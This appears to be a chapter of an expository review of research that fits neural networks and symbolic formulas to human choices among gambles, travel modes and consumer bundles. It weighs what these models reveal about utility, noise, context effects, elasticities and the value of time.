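Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about choices between lotteries, so experiments with gambles come closer than most data to revealing a utility function in the full sense. These experiments have no planted reward to check a model against, but researchers can build rival theories of choice into neural networks and compare how well the networks predict people's choices.

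### A ladder of networks

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. Online participants chose between gambles in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in any earlier dataset. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, now known as choices13k, gives an example. Machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and loses $1 with a 5% chance. Machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 with a 5% chance. Machine A pays more on average ($24.65 against $21.10), but it can lose money and Machine B cannot.

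Peterson and colleagues trained a series of networks to predict the share of participants who choose each gamble, gradually removing restrictions on the networks. If a less restricted network predicts new problems better, its extra freedom probably captures something that people do. In the table, a gamble pays x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …. The last column gives the share of new problems in which the model correctly predicted the majority's choice.

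| Model | Formula | Correct majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Learned utility | V = sum of u(xᵢ) × pᵢ | 81.41% |
| Learned utility and probability weighting | V = sum of u(xᵢ) × w(pᵢ) | 82.33% |
| Context-dependent | P(A) = g(payoffs and probabilities of both gambles) | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | V = sum of u(xᵢ) × w(pᵢ), with u and w adapted to each pair | 84.15% |

The two learned-curve models use the logit choice rule, in which the probability of choosing gamble A, P(A), is proportional to exp(ηV(A)), and η measures how consistently people choose. Economists usually assume a formula for u and w, such as a power function, but these models use small neural networks to learn the curves.

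No model could predict every majority choice correctly, because the samples are small. *SimBench* reports an average of 17 responses per question. If 55% of the population prefer A and each person chooses once, the majority will still choose B in about a third of samples of that size.

The learned utility curve closely resembled those economists had proposed. Each extra dollar added less utility than the one before, and the curve treated gains and losses differently. With only a quarter of the data, it predicted choices better than any of the classic formulas. The learned weighting curve exaggerated medium and low probabilities, but much less than in most earlier work. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their wider range of problems. If the strength of probability weighting depends on the questions asked, the curve is not a fixed feature of people's preferences.

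### The influence of the other gamble

Peterson and colleagues also tried a network that could assign any value to a gamble, as long as the value depended only on that gamble. It improved on probability weighting by more than probability weighting had improved on learned utility. Having the network process both gambles together then brought the largest improvement.

This result counts against the idea that each gamble has one fixed utility. The network with free values could represent any utility function over gambles, including those that violate the independence axiom, so a poor formula for value can't explain why it fell short. Apart from the logit rule, its only restriction was that a gamble's value could not depend on the alternative.

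They let the curves depend on other features of the problem to find out which information about the alternative mattered. Making u depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble helped only slightly, but making it depend on the payoffs in both gambles helped a lot. Adding the probabilities helped little beyond that. The value of a $20 prize therefore seems to depend on what the other gamble pays.

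The mixture of theories is a readable model built from two utility curves and two probability weighting curves. One utility curve is symmetric between gains and losses, and the other is loss-averse. One weighting curve leaves probabilities unchanged, and the other exaggerates low ones. A neural network takes both gambles as input and sets how much of each curve to use. If one gamble is clearly better, the model instead predicts a fixed split of choices between the two, without using the curves. The mix of utility curves depended mainly on the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and how much the payoffs varied. The model therefore has no single value for how much more people dislike losses than they like gains.

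The differences in accuracy are modest. Replacing learned utility with the context-dependent network corrects the predicted majority choice in about 34 problems out of 1,000. A single utility curve already achieves most of the network's accuracy in forecasting choices.

Pooling choices across people can also make them look context-dependent when every individual has a fixed utility function. Suppose half of the participants prefer a sure $9 to a 50% chance of $20, the other half prefer the gamble, and nobody makes mistakes. If the prize rises to $21, perhaps 52% choose the gamble over the $9. But if participants choose between the $21 and $20 gambles, all of them choose the $21 gamble. A model with one score per gamble has to give the $20 gamble the same score as the $9 and the $21 gamble a score 0.08 higher, so it predicts that only 52% choose the $21 gamble over the $20 one.

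Peterson and colleagues got similar results in a second experiment with 1,000 problems, including when they evaluated the models on individual participants. They also adapted the mixture of theories to individuals in the main data, where its mean squared error was 0.058, against 0.063 for the best conventional version of prospect theory. Pooling is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the mixture's advantage in predicting individuals' choices is small.

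### Noise that looks like a preference

If a network has learned how people in general choose, it should also predict choices in other experiments. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, using choices13k and laboratory data from students in Israel. The table gives the mean squared error times 100 on problems kept out of training. An error of 0.53 means that predicted shares typically miss by about 7 percentage points, and 2.77 means about 17.

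| Network | Laboratory data | choices13k |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on laboratory data | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Trained on laboratory data, with noise added | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Context-dependent network trained on choices13k | 2.01 | 1.33 |

Both networks did much worse on the dataset they were not trained on. Training on choices13k did not solve this problem, even though it is far larger than the laboratory dataset.

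The laboratory data and choices13k differed most clearly on problems with stochastic dominance, where one gamble is at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more, and is more likely to do so for some amounts. For example, gamble A pays $96 with a 90% chance, $14 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 5% chance. Gamble B pays $96 with an 85% chance, $90 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 10% chance. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose A. In 95% of such problems, the share of people who chose the better gamble was between 84% and 100% in the laboratory, but between 62% and 97% in choices13k.

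Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants chose more randomly than the laboratory participants. To adjust the laboratory network's predictions, they assumed that 27.6% of the online participants guessed. For everyone else, they multiplied the log-odds of each choice by 0.62, which moves predictions towards an even split. If the network predicts that 95% of people choose a gamble, the multiplication lowers this to 86%, and including the guessers lowers it to 76%. These changes removed more than half of the gap between the networks. Thomas and colleagues fitted both numbers to choices13k, so this is not purely a test of transfer, but two numbers give a model very little freedom.

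Guessing can badly distort a learned utility curve. Suppose people choose between a sure amount of money and nothing. The careful participants value money linearly, with a score that rises by 1 for every $5, and choose according to the logit rule. Another 27.6% of participants guess.

| Amount | True score | Careful people who take it | All people who take it | Score fitted to all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
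| $5 | 1 | 73% | 67% | 0.70 |
| $10 | 2 | 88% | 78% | 1.24 |
| $20 | 4 | 98% | 85% | 1.73 |
| $40 | 8 | 99.97% | 86% | 1.83 |

Careful participants value the second $20 as much as the first, but the fitted curve is almost flat between $20 and $40, as if people hardly cared about the extra money.

Guessing also creates a false context effect. If the same people choose between $40 and $20, the true utilities differ by 4 and 85% take the $40. The logit rule needs a gap of 1.73 to match that rate, but the fitted scores in the table differ by only 0.10. No single utility curve fits both kinds of choice, so a network that takes both options as input together will predict better, even though every careful participant has a fixed utility function.

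Guessing can't fully account for the results of Peterson and colleagues, because it never changes which gamble the majority prefers, and the context-dependent network predicted more majorities correctly. But a curve distorted by guessing could mispredict some majorities, so part of the network's gain may still come from noise. Oprea's guaranteed payments and choices in which one gamble stochastically dominates the other can help researchers measure such errors.

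Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that laboratory participants also often fail to follow instructions, and they don't conclude that the laboratory data are correct. The experiments differed in other ways too, including payment. Students in the 2015 laboratory study earned 45 shekels on average, while the online workers received $0.75 plus a bonus.

The bonus also makes the curves harder to interpret. According to the question quoted in *SimBench*, participants received 10% of their winnings as a bonus, and a negative result set the bonus to zero. A participant who lost $30 therefore got the same bonus as one who lost $1 or won nothing. The loss-averse curve in the mixture of theories describes reactions to losses that people never had to pay. They may have carried over a habit of avoiding losses from ordinary life, but we can't tell from these data how strongly they would react to losing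 real money.

Feature attribution would not have revealed the noise. Thomas and colleagues tried to explain why the network trained on laboratory data and the one trained on choices13k made different predictions. In a linear regression, the raw payoffs, probabilities and a few other basic features of the problem accounted for only 12% of the variation in this difference. Adding measures from economics and psychology, such as dominance and the difference in average payoff, raised the figure to 58%. They found that Shapley values for the basic features did not readily recover these more useful measures. The Shapley values showed that large payoffs and probabilities mattered, but not that one group of participants was making more mistakes.

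### Errors that depend on difficulty

The noise model of Thomas and colleagues applies the same rule to every problem, but people may make more errors when a choice is hard. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied this in games where the payoff also depends on another person's choice. They collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games.

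In one of their games, the participant chooses A or B while another player chooses C or D.

| Participant's choice | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17 for the participant, 20 for the other | 30 for the participant, 7 for the other |
| B | 34 for the participant, 2 for the other | 15 for the participant, 2 for the other |

A participant who expects the other player to choose at random would value A at 23.5 and B at 24.5, ignoring risk, and so would slightly prefer B. A participant who also considers the other player's incentives notices that C is never worse than D for the other player and is better if the participant chooses A. The other player will therefore probably choose C, which makes B worth close to 34 and A close to 17.

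Zhu and colleagues applied the logit rule to the gap in expected utility between A and B, given the participant's beliefs about the other player. They multiplied this gap by η, so a higher η means fewer errors. They scored each model by its completeness, which is its improvement in prediction over random guessing as a percentage of an unconstrained neural network's improvement.

The Nash equilibrium, in which both players respond perfectly to each other, scored 22%. A model with one step of reasoning, random errors and risk aversion scored 82%. A model with two steps of reasoning scored 96% when a network set, for each game, the participants' error rate and the error rate they expect from the other player. Letting the number of steps vary as well raised the score to 97%.

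In the 96% model, people have the same utility function for money in every game, and only the errors vary. Much of the apparent context dependence could therefore be a difference in how well people act on stable preferences. The fit alone doesn't prove this, because Zhu and colleagues did not try letting the utility function vary from game to game, which might also have fit the data well.

But they also have evidence that doesn't come from the choices. They built an index of complexity from features of each game, such as the number of reasoning steps it requires, and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 people. Participants took longer over games with a higher index (a correlation of 0.23) and were less certain that they had chosen well (0.24). These correlations are weak, but we would have no reason to expect either if only people's tastes had changed. Both results also fit Oprea's finding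 that people value even riskless payments oddly when the description is complicated.

### Neural-network utility

Economists can also keep one fixed utility per gamble and make its form more flexible. *Logit neural-network utility* (Hsieh, Ke and colleagues, 2025) does this and specifies exactly what its model assumes about behaviour. The network takes as input the probability of each possible prize in a gamble. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. A weighted sum of probabilities is an expected utility, so the network can be read as describing a person who considers several expected utility functions and combines them. The final output is the gamble's utility, which goes into the logit rule.

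They prove that choice frequencies take this form if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Positivity: people choose every available option at least occasionally.
- Independence from irrelevant alternatives: the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer.
- Continuity: people's choice frequencies don't jump when a gamble changes very slightly.
- Weak local bi-invariance: roughly, a version of the independence axiom holds among gambles that are close to each other, and equal differences in utility produce equal odds.

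The last axiom allows violations of the independence axiom like those of Tversky and Kahneman's money managers, who were drawn to a sure prize. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that this attraction would fade if the risky option were almost safe, as in a choice between a sure $1 million and a gamble that pays at least $1 million with 99.7% probability and $0.5 million otherwise. They therefore require consistency only among similar gambles.

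A general network trained on so little data would mostly learn noise, so they designed "behavioral neurons" for effects that psychologists had already documented. A certainty-effect neuron for prize i outputs max(pᵢ − η, 0), where η is now a threshold. If η is 0.9, the neuron outputs 0.1 for a sure prize and 0 for one with an 80% chance. A positive weight on this output adds a bonus for near-certain prizes.

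A reference-dependence neuron responds to losses relative to a reference point γ:

L = max(sum of pᵢ × max(γ − xᵢ, 0) − ε, 0)

U = V − λL

Here V is an ordinary expected utility, ε is the size of expected loss that people ignore, and λ is the weight on larger losses. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of winning $30 and a 50% chance of losing $10, γ is 0, ε and λ are both 2, and V is the average payoff.

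1. The average payoff is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10.
2. The expected loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5.
3. The neuron subtracts the threshold and outputs 5 − 2 = 3.
4. The utility is 10 − 2 × 3 = 4.

A smaller gamble has a 50% chance of winning $12 and a 50% chance of losing $2. Its average payoff is $5. Its expected loss of $1 is below the threshold, so the neuron outputs 0 and the utility stays at 5. The logit rule predicts that 73% of people choose this gamble over the larger one. Without the neuron, it would predict that 99% choose the larger one.

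Hsieh and colleagues trained their models on 169 problems from a 2018 competition in predicting choices and tested them on 45 others. The errors are again mean squared errors times 100.

| Model | Test error |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a separate utility for every prize | 19.47 |
| Expected utility, with a standard curve | 1.98 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.98 |
| Network, certainty-effect neurons only | 2.04 |
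| Network, reference-dependence neurons only | 1.84 |
| Network, both kinds of neuron | 1.74 |

The networks reported here have two hidden layers and also include the standard expected utility curve. The model in the top row learned a utility function without restrictions. It fitted its training data better than the standard curve did, but its predictions for new problems were useless. The best network reduced the typical prediction error from about 14 percentage points under expected utility to 13.

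Nearly all of this advantage came from mixed gambles, which can lead to either a gain or a loss. On the 25 test problems that included them, the best trained network had an error of 1.16, against 2.24 for expected utility and 2.28 for prospect theory. The overall errors imply that the three models had almost equal errors on the other 20 problems, about 1.6 or 1.7. The comparison favors the network because Hsieh and colleagues used the run with the lowest test error out of 15. That run had an overall error of 1.36, well below the average of 1.74.

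The structure of the network suggests why mixed gambles, which combine gains and losses, matter. Most of the learned reference points were close to zero. Relative to zero, a gamble with only gains has an expected loss of zero, and a gamble with only losses has an expected loss that is a weighted sum of probabilities, just like an expected utility. In both cases the network behaves much like expected utility with a bonus for near-certainty, and the extra neurons matter mainly for mixed gambles.

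Ordinary loss aversion doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation, since prospect theory includes it and still did poorly on these problems. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that people may respond to the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing. They also point out that most recent studies in which expected utility did well involved only gains.

The model is close to a utility function in the economists' sense because it gives each gamble one value and rules out cyclic preferences. But these properties are assumptions of the model, not findings. The experiment doesn't test whether a gamble's value changes with the alternative offered, and Peterson and colleagues found that this effect was the most important one in their data.

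### Behavioural theory as an input

Other researchers have given up the single utility function and use psychological theory mainly to improve predictions. BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) is a model that simulates thousands of people choosing between two gambles. Each simulated person adds up three things: the estimated difference in average payoff, the difference in a few imagined outcomes, and a random error. They imagine outcomes in four ways:

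- treating all outcomes as equally likely
- considering only whether the result is a gain or a loss
- expecting the worst
- trying to avoid regret about the gamble they turned down

The errors are smaller when one gamble dominates the other.

Plonsky and colleagues' *Predicting Human Decisions with Behavioral Theories and Machine Learning* uses ideas from BEAST as inputs to a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. This hybrid won the 2018 competition, beat deep networks on large datasets, and predicted well across different kinds of experiment. The 2019 version advises researchers with little data to start from the psychological theory that predicts best. The 2025 version finds that a psychological theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful, and even when the theory predicts poorly on its own.

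Thomas and colleagues found that BEAST alone had an error of 2.53 on choices13k, far higher than that of any network trained on those data. Yet when they trained a network first on choices simulated by BEAST and then on choices13k, its error on new choices13k problems fell from 1.30 to 1.00, and its error on the laboratory data fell from 1.94 to 1.38.

Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that these hybrids predict better than their own utility networks, but expect that the hybrids can violate transitivity. That risk is probably acceptable for forecasting. The hybrids are less useful for learning what people prefer, because their inputs include pessimism and the avoidance of regret, and they have no separate term for what a gamble is worth to the person. In *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky take a middle course.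 They rewrite BEAST so that a computer can learn its settings from data while its parts keep their psychological meaning.

### Searching for formulas

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data, so the result is readable from the start. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (Hong, Fan and Wang, 2026) applied this method to choices13k. The program combined and altered formulas at random, kept the most accurate ones at each level of complexity, and had a language model suggest improvements. The study used 8,931 problems, a different selection from the 9,831 that Peterson and colleagues used.

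| Type of formula | Correct majorities | Mean squared error × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoffs | 77.2% | 2.56 |
| Expected utility | 81.3% | 2.21 |
| Prospect theory | 82.4% | 2.00 |
| Prospect-theory values, with A's and B's advantages treated separately | 81.1% | 1.90 |

The program arrived at the same theories that economists and psychologists had developed over centuries, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the instructions described the language model as an expert in behavioural decision models, and it was certainly trained on text about prospect theory. Hong and colleagues note that their version of prospect theory predicts more majority choices than the neural version (82.4% against 82.33%), but such a small difference is not meaningful when the two figures come from different sets of problems.

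The formulas are not quite utility functions either, because they have separate constants for gambles A and B, so a gamble's value can depend on its label. The formula with the lowest error correctly predicts the majority's choice less often than expected utility does, so which formula best describes people's preferences depends on the scoring measure. *OptScientist* (2026) gives theory an even larger role. Its AI agent turns existing theories of choice into candidate variables before the search for formulas begins.

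Hong and colleagues also ran an experiment with 2,640 people that shows how much a learned rule can depend on presentation. Participants played a supplier who could promote a product to one of two customers. In one problem, the promotion would raise customer A's chance of buying from 10% to 11%, or customer B's from 5% to 10%. Half of the participants saw only these figures. The others also saw the resulting chances of making no sales, one sale or two, which anyone could calculate from the original figures.

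The extra figures changed people's choices without helping them make more sales. When the promotion would raise both customers' chances equally, participants who had not seen the extra figures had a stronger preference for the customer who was already more likely to buy. A formula that predicted these participants' choices well had an error of 5.69 for those who had seen the figures. Adding a prospect-theory valuation of the displayed chances reduced the error to 2.78. A utility function defined only on outcomes and their probabilities can't explain the difference between the groups, because both faced the same options.

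## Neural utility functions fitted to travel and consumer choices

Transport planners usually want to estimate how many drivers a toll would move onto trains, what an hour of travel time is worth, and how much people would gain from cheaper trips. Economists estimate these quantities with logit models fitted to surveys and purchases. Neural networks can estimate them too, but some of these estimates are much more reliable than others.

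### Market shares and elasticities in Singapore

Wang and colleagues used a July 2017 survey in which 2,073 people in Singapore chose among walking, public transport, ride-hailing, driving and an autonomous vehicle. Each person considered seven hypothetical trips with different costs and times, and the final dataset contains 8,418 choices. They tried 100 network designs and picked the one that predicted best, which had five hidden layers. They then trained this design 100 times on the same 5,050 choices, so the runs differed only because of randomness in training, such as in the starting weights. The networks were 5 to 8 percentage points more accurate than a standard logit model, in which utility is a weighted sum of the inputs.

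A mode's market share is its average predicted probability across travellers. The table compares the predictions with the 1,684 actual choices kept for testing.

| Mode | True share | Average of 100 networks | Standard logit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 9.5% | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Public transport | 23.9% | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| Ride-hailing | 10.8% | 10.2% | 1.3% |
| Driving | 44.5% | 46.9% | 68.6% |
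| Autonomous vehicle | 11.2% | 10.5% | 2.2% |

The networks' shares were also stable, with a standard deviation of only 1 or 2 percentage points between runs. But this is weak evidence that they learned anyone's preferences. The last layer of such a network adds a constant to each option's score, and training can improve the fit by adjusting that constant until the option's average predicted probability equals its share in the training data. A network can therefore get the shares right even if it has learned the wrong effect of cost. A logit model with a constant for each mode has the same property. The large errors in the last column therefore suggest that the comparison model lacked these constants, or that its shares were counts of each traveller's most likely choice.

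Elasticities depend on what the network has learned about cost. The elasticity of a choice probability P with respect to an input x is

E = (∂P/∂x) × (x/P)

which is roughly the percentage change in P when x rises by 1%. If a 1% increase in the cost of driving reduces its share from 45% to 44.1%, the elasticity is −2.

Averaged over the 100 runs, the elasticity of driving with respect to its own cost was −1.9, and that of public transport was −4.3. Both signs make sense, but the standard deviations between runs were 5.0 and 9.6. If the elasticities followed a normal distribution, about a third of the runs would give a positive elasticity for each mode, meaning that people use it more when its cost rises. The averages are much more precise than the estimates from single runs, because averaging 100 runs divides the standard deviation by ten.

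Averaging doesn't remove errors that the runs have in common. The average elasticity of walking with respect to the cost of ride-hailing was −2.4, about three standard errors from zero. This means that people walk less when ride-hailing gets more expensive, although one would expect them to walk more. The standard error covers only random variation between training runs. It leaves out the uncertainty from surveying 2,073 people instead of everyone, because all 100 networks were trained on data from the same respondents.

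### The log-sum welfare measure

To put a dollar value on a change in prices, Wang and colleagues used the welfare formula described earlier, known as the log-sum:

W = sum over travellers i of (1/αᵢ) × log[exp(Vᵢ₁) + exp(Vᵢ₂) + … + exp(Vᵢⱼ)]

Here Vᵢ₁ to Vᵢⱼ are traveller i's utilities for the J options, and αᵢ is the utility of one extra dollar. As in the soft Bellman equation, the logarithm is the expected utility of the best option, apart from a constant. (Whether it measures well-being is a separate question.)

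Suppose a traveller can drive or take the train, both with a utility of 0, and a dollar is worth 0.4 units of utility. Cutting the cost of driving by $1 raises its utility to 0.4, so the log of the summed exponentials rises from log 2 ≈ 0.69 to log(exp(0.4) + 1) ≈ 0.91. Dividing the difference by 0.4 converts it to dollars and gives an average gain of 55 cents per trip. About 50 cents of this comes from the half of trips the traveller would have driven anyway, each of which is now a dollar cheaper. The other 5 cents comes from the extra driving trips, as the chance of driving rises from 50% to 60% and each extra trip brings a benefit of less than a dollar.

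Wang and colleagues calculated the gain from a one-dollar cut in the cost of driving as about $520 with the networks and $491 with the standard model. They call the agreement intuitive but don't say whose gains the totals include. If the totals cover the 1,684 test choices, the gains are 31 and 29 cents per choice, which is too low. As in the example, the gain per choice should be at least one dollar times the share of trips that people would have driven anyway. With 44.5% of people driving, the total should be at least $749, and the standard model predicted even more driving than that. Either the totals cover fewer choices or the conversion into money was unusual, so it is hard to tell what the agreement confirms.

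A more basic problem is that choices don't determine the log-sum of this kind of network. Every input feeds into every option's score, so a cut in the cost of driving can change the score of the train. Compare two networks that respond to the cut in the example differently:

| Network | Driving score | Train score | Chance of driving | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises to 0.4 | Stays at 0 | 60% | +$0.55 |
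| B | Stays at 0 | Falls to −0.4 | 60% | −$0.45 |

The networks predict the same behaviour at both prices, so no choice data can distinguish them, but network B implies that a price cut makes the traveller worse off. In general, adding the same amount to all the scores changes the log-sum but not the choice probabilities. If that amount can vary with prices, the welfare effect of a price change could be anything. The average over 100 runs then depends partly on which of these equivalent solutions training tends to produce.

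### Three runs, three demand curves

Wang and colleagues also plotted how the probability of driving changes with the cost of driving, with all other inputs held at their averages. They singled out three of the 100 runs, which predicted 60.2%, 59.5% and 58.6% of the test choices correctly. The best and worst of these differ by only about 27 choices out of 1,684.

The curves, however, were very different. In the first run, the chance of driving fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rose from $7 to $9. A planner who relied on this run would expect a $2 toll to stop most people who now pay $7 from driving. In the third run, the chance of driving rose steeply once the cost passed $25, where the survey had few examples. The average of all 100 curves was much more sensible, falling fastest between $5 and $20 and rising only slightly above $25. Even so, the average prediction was that people would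 use public transport less as the cost of driving rose above $20, which seems unlikely.

Slopes vary so much because training rewards accurate predictions, and a curve can be accurate almost everywhere and still have the wrong slope. Suppose the true chance of driving falls by 1 percentage point per dollar, and a network adds a smooth ripple that moves its curve up and down by 1 point every $2. Its predictions are never off by more than 1 point, but its slope swings between about −4 and +2 points per dollar. The average slope over a whole number of ripples is still exactly −1, because it depends only on the curve's height at the two ends. Averaging over travellers with different costs therefore cancels most of the ripples' effect on the slope. Averaging over runs also does this, because each run puts the ripples in different places.

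The value of time is even less stable, because it is the ratio of two slopes and becomes very large when the cost slope is close to zero. In one run, the median value of time in the test data was $27.80 an hour, but the value was negative for a sizeable group of people. Wang and colleagues consider the median plausible because earlier research put the value of time between 21% and 254% of the hourly wage. They applied these percentages to the average American wage, although the survey was in Singapore. The resulting range, about $6 to $70, is wide enough to include estimates half or twice as large as theirs.

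Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, object that reliable population averages are not enough, because planners need to know how a particular group would respond to a toll or a new subway line. They and others have therefore built economic assumptions into the networks.

### Separate utilities for each option

The simplest change is to make each option's score depend only on its own attributes and the traveller's characteristics. In 2020, Wang and colleagues tested this design on the Singapore survey. For networks of a typical size, it reduced the number of weights from about three million to half a million.

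| Model | Singapore survey | Choices between two trains |
|---|---|---|
| Best network with separate utilities | 61.0% | 71.4% |
| Best fully connected network | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Standard logit model | 51.2% | 67.9% |

The table gives the share of test choices that each model predicted correctly. The restriction helped in Singapore but made little difference in the train data, which had only 2,929 choices. Under the restriction, only the driving score can respond to the cost of driving, which rules out Network B and removes the ambiguity in the log-sum.

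The drawback of this design is independence from irrelevant alternatives. If a toll reduces a traveller's chance of driving from 45% to 34%, the chances of all the other options must rise by the same proportion, from 55% to 66% in total. A 10% chance of walking becomes 12%, and a 20% chance of taking public transport becomes 24%, even if the bus is a much closer substitute for the car than walking is. The design also cannot represent people who judge a fare by comparing it with other fares.

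Wang and colleagues take the higher accuracy in Singapore as evidence that people evaluate each option by its own attributes. A simpler explanation is that a network with fewer weights overfits less. They also show theoretically that a false restriction can still improve predictions in a small dataset, and that this advantage may shrink as the data grow. In Peterson and colleagues' much larger experiment with gambles, the network that processed both options together predicted better.

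### TasteNet

Han and colleagues restrict the network further. In their model, TasteNet, an economist writes down the utility function, and a network supplies only the weights, which depend on characteristics such as age and income. A simple version is

V = constant − cost − v(person) × time

where v is the output of the network. Because the weight on cost is fixed at −1, v is the person's value of time. Passing the network's output through an exponential function ensures that v is never negative.

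They first tested TasteNet on 14,000 simulated choices by people whose value of time depended on income, full-time work, flexible hours and interactions among them. For people outside the original data, its estimates of the value of time were off by an average of $0.28 an hour, compared with $1.57 and $2.27 for two logit models that left out some of the interactions. TasteNet had an advantage because the simulated people followed its formula exactly, with only the function v left unknown.

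They then applied TasteNet to a survey about Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic railway, with 10,692 choices among the existing train, the new railway and the car. TasteNet predicted 70.3% of the test choices correctly, against 67.8% for the most detailed logit model. Its average values of time were higher than the logit model's by 26% for the train, 17% for Swissmetro and about 24% for the car. For the train, the values were roughly 140 and 111 Swiss francs an hour, a difference that could easily decide whether a faster line appears worth building.

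Han and colleagues trust the higher values because TasteNet predicts better. Better prediction is some evidence for them, but the estimates also depend on the model's assumptions. The logit rule already fixes the size of the random term, so setting the weight on cost to −1 assumes that a given price difference changes everyone's log-odds by the same known amount. If some respondents answer carelessly and so respond half as strongly to both cost and time, their value of time is unchanged, but the model can't reduce the weight on cost, so it has to distort the weight on time. The formula also assumes that a person dislikes every minute equally. Unless the economist adds an interaction between cost and time, it can't represent the commuter in the earlier example, for whom each minute was worse on an expensive trip.

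### Residual networks and monotone networks

A gentler approach is to start from an existing theory and let a network correct it. Wang, Mo and Zhao (2020), in *Theory-based residual neural networks*, define utility as

V = (1 − δ) × V(theory) + δ × V(network)

where δ is between 0 and 1. With a small δ, the theory provides the overall shape and the network makes local adjustments. Suppose the theory has a slope of −0.4 per dollar and the network, because of a ripple, has a slope of +0.5. If δ is 0.1, the combined slope is 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.31, so utility still falls as the cost rises.

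They built versions from the logit model, prospect theory and hyperbolic discounting, and tested them on the Singapore survey and on two datasets about risk and delay. With some exceptions, the combined models predicted better than the theories alone and modestly better than the networks alone. The combined models were also less sensitive than the networks to small changes in the inputs.

This design assumes that the theory is roughly right and that something keeps the network's output small. A network can offset a δ of 0.1 by making its scores ten times larger, so δ restrains the network only when combined with a penalty on large weights or a limit on training. The coefficients in the theory part don't have their usual meaning, because the network may add to them or cancel them.

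A monotone network, in which a higher cost never raises an option's utility, would have prevented the rise above $25 in the Singapore curve. It would still have allowed the sudden drop between $7 and $9, which goes in the right direction but is implausibly large.

### Newer tests of the value of time

Work since 2025 confirms that accurate networks can give absurd values of time. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) used data on real trips in New York City to compare fully connected networks with its own model, whose structure is based on choice theory. The fully connected networks predicted about as well, but their median value of time was negative, which, taken literally, means that the typical traveler would pay for a slower trip. The median was negative with or without a penalty on large weights.

 

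*Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for graph networks, in which the predictions for one person can depend on data about connected people. A standard logit model put the value of time at $12.64 an hour. A general-purpose graph network gave negative median values of time for both car and public transport, while versions designed around choice theory gave plausible ones. The median was implausible in both papers, so averaging over the population doesn't always make an unrestricted network's estimates plausible.

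In *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025), most models had median values of time close to those of logit models, especially for public transport. However, these medians include only travellers for whom both a higher cost and a longer trip lowered utility. The share of travellers who met this condition varied considerably between models, especially for cars. Leaving out the others removes the clearest failures from the comparison, so a reader needs to know that share as well as the median. Even among the remaining travellers, several networks produced some extreme values.

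The problem also affects foundation models, large networks trained in advance on broad data. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026) simulated increases of 10%, 20% and 50% that should reduce demand for an option. For some options, the foundation model's raw predictions of demand rose instead. When the paper put the same predictions inside a choice model with built-in restrictions, the responses for these options had the right sign. The restrictions supplied that sign, so it isn't evidence that the foundation model had learned how people respond.

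### PEARL and revealed preference

Shopping data show how much people buy as well as what they choose. If a household bought bundle A when it could have afforded bundle B, economists say it revealed a preference for A. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if these comparisons contain no contradictory cycles, some utility function explains all the purchases. In this function, more of a good is always better, and a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either.

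Grześkiewicz (2025), in *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes*, uses this theory to train a neural network. The algorithm, called PEARL, first checks the data for cycles and adjusts the purchases if it finds any. It then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the utility of what the consumer bought, using the current network.
2. Find the cheapest bundle that would give the same utility at the same prices.
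3. Change the network's weights to reduce the gap between the cost of that bundle and what the consumer spent.

Suppose a consumer with $100 buys 20 units of a good that costs $2 and 20 units of another that costs $3. If the current utility function is the square root of the product of the two quantities, the purchase has a utility of 20. The cheapest bundle with that utility costs $97.98, so the consumer seems to have wasted $2.02. If the function instead raises the quantities to the powers 0.4 and 0.6 before multiplying them, no cheaper bundle gives as much utility, so none of the money seems wasted.

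The network is input-concave. Restrictions on its weights and on the functions in its layers ensure that utility rises with every good and that mixtures are at least as good as extremes. These restrictions were essential in a test with two goods, where the best concave network had a prediction error of 0.009 units, while two ordinary networks trained in the same way had errors of 15 and 24 units.

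All the results Grześkiewicz reports come from simulated consumers, whose utility function was a product of powers like the one in the example. She compared PEARL with seven standard prediction methods. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most accurate of the seven throughout. The table gives root mean squared errors in units of goods.

| Simulated purchases | Goods | PEARL, concave network | PEARL, true formula | XGBoost |
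|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 1.984 |
| No noise | 5 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.291 |
| Random noise | 2 | 0.238 | 1.679 | 1.857 |
| Random noise | 5 | 0.830 | 2.664 | 2.107 |
| Tastes and prices shift together | 2 | 2.197 | 2.018 | 3.234 |
| Tastes and prices shift together | 5 | 3.065 | 4.530 | 3.846 |

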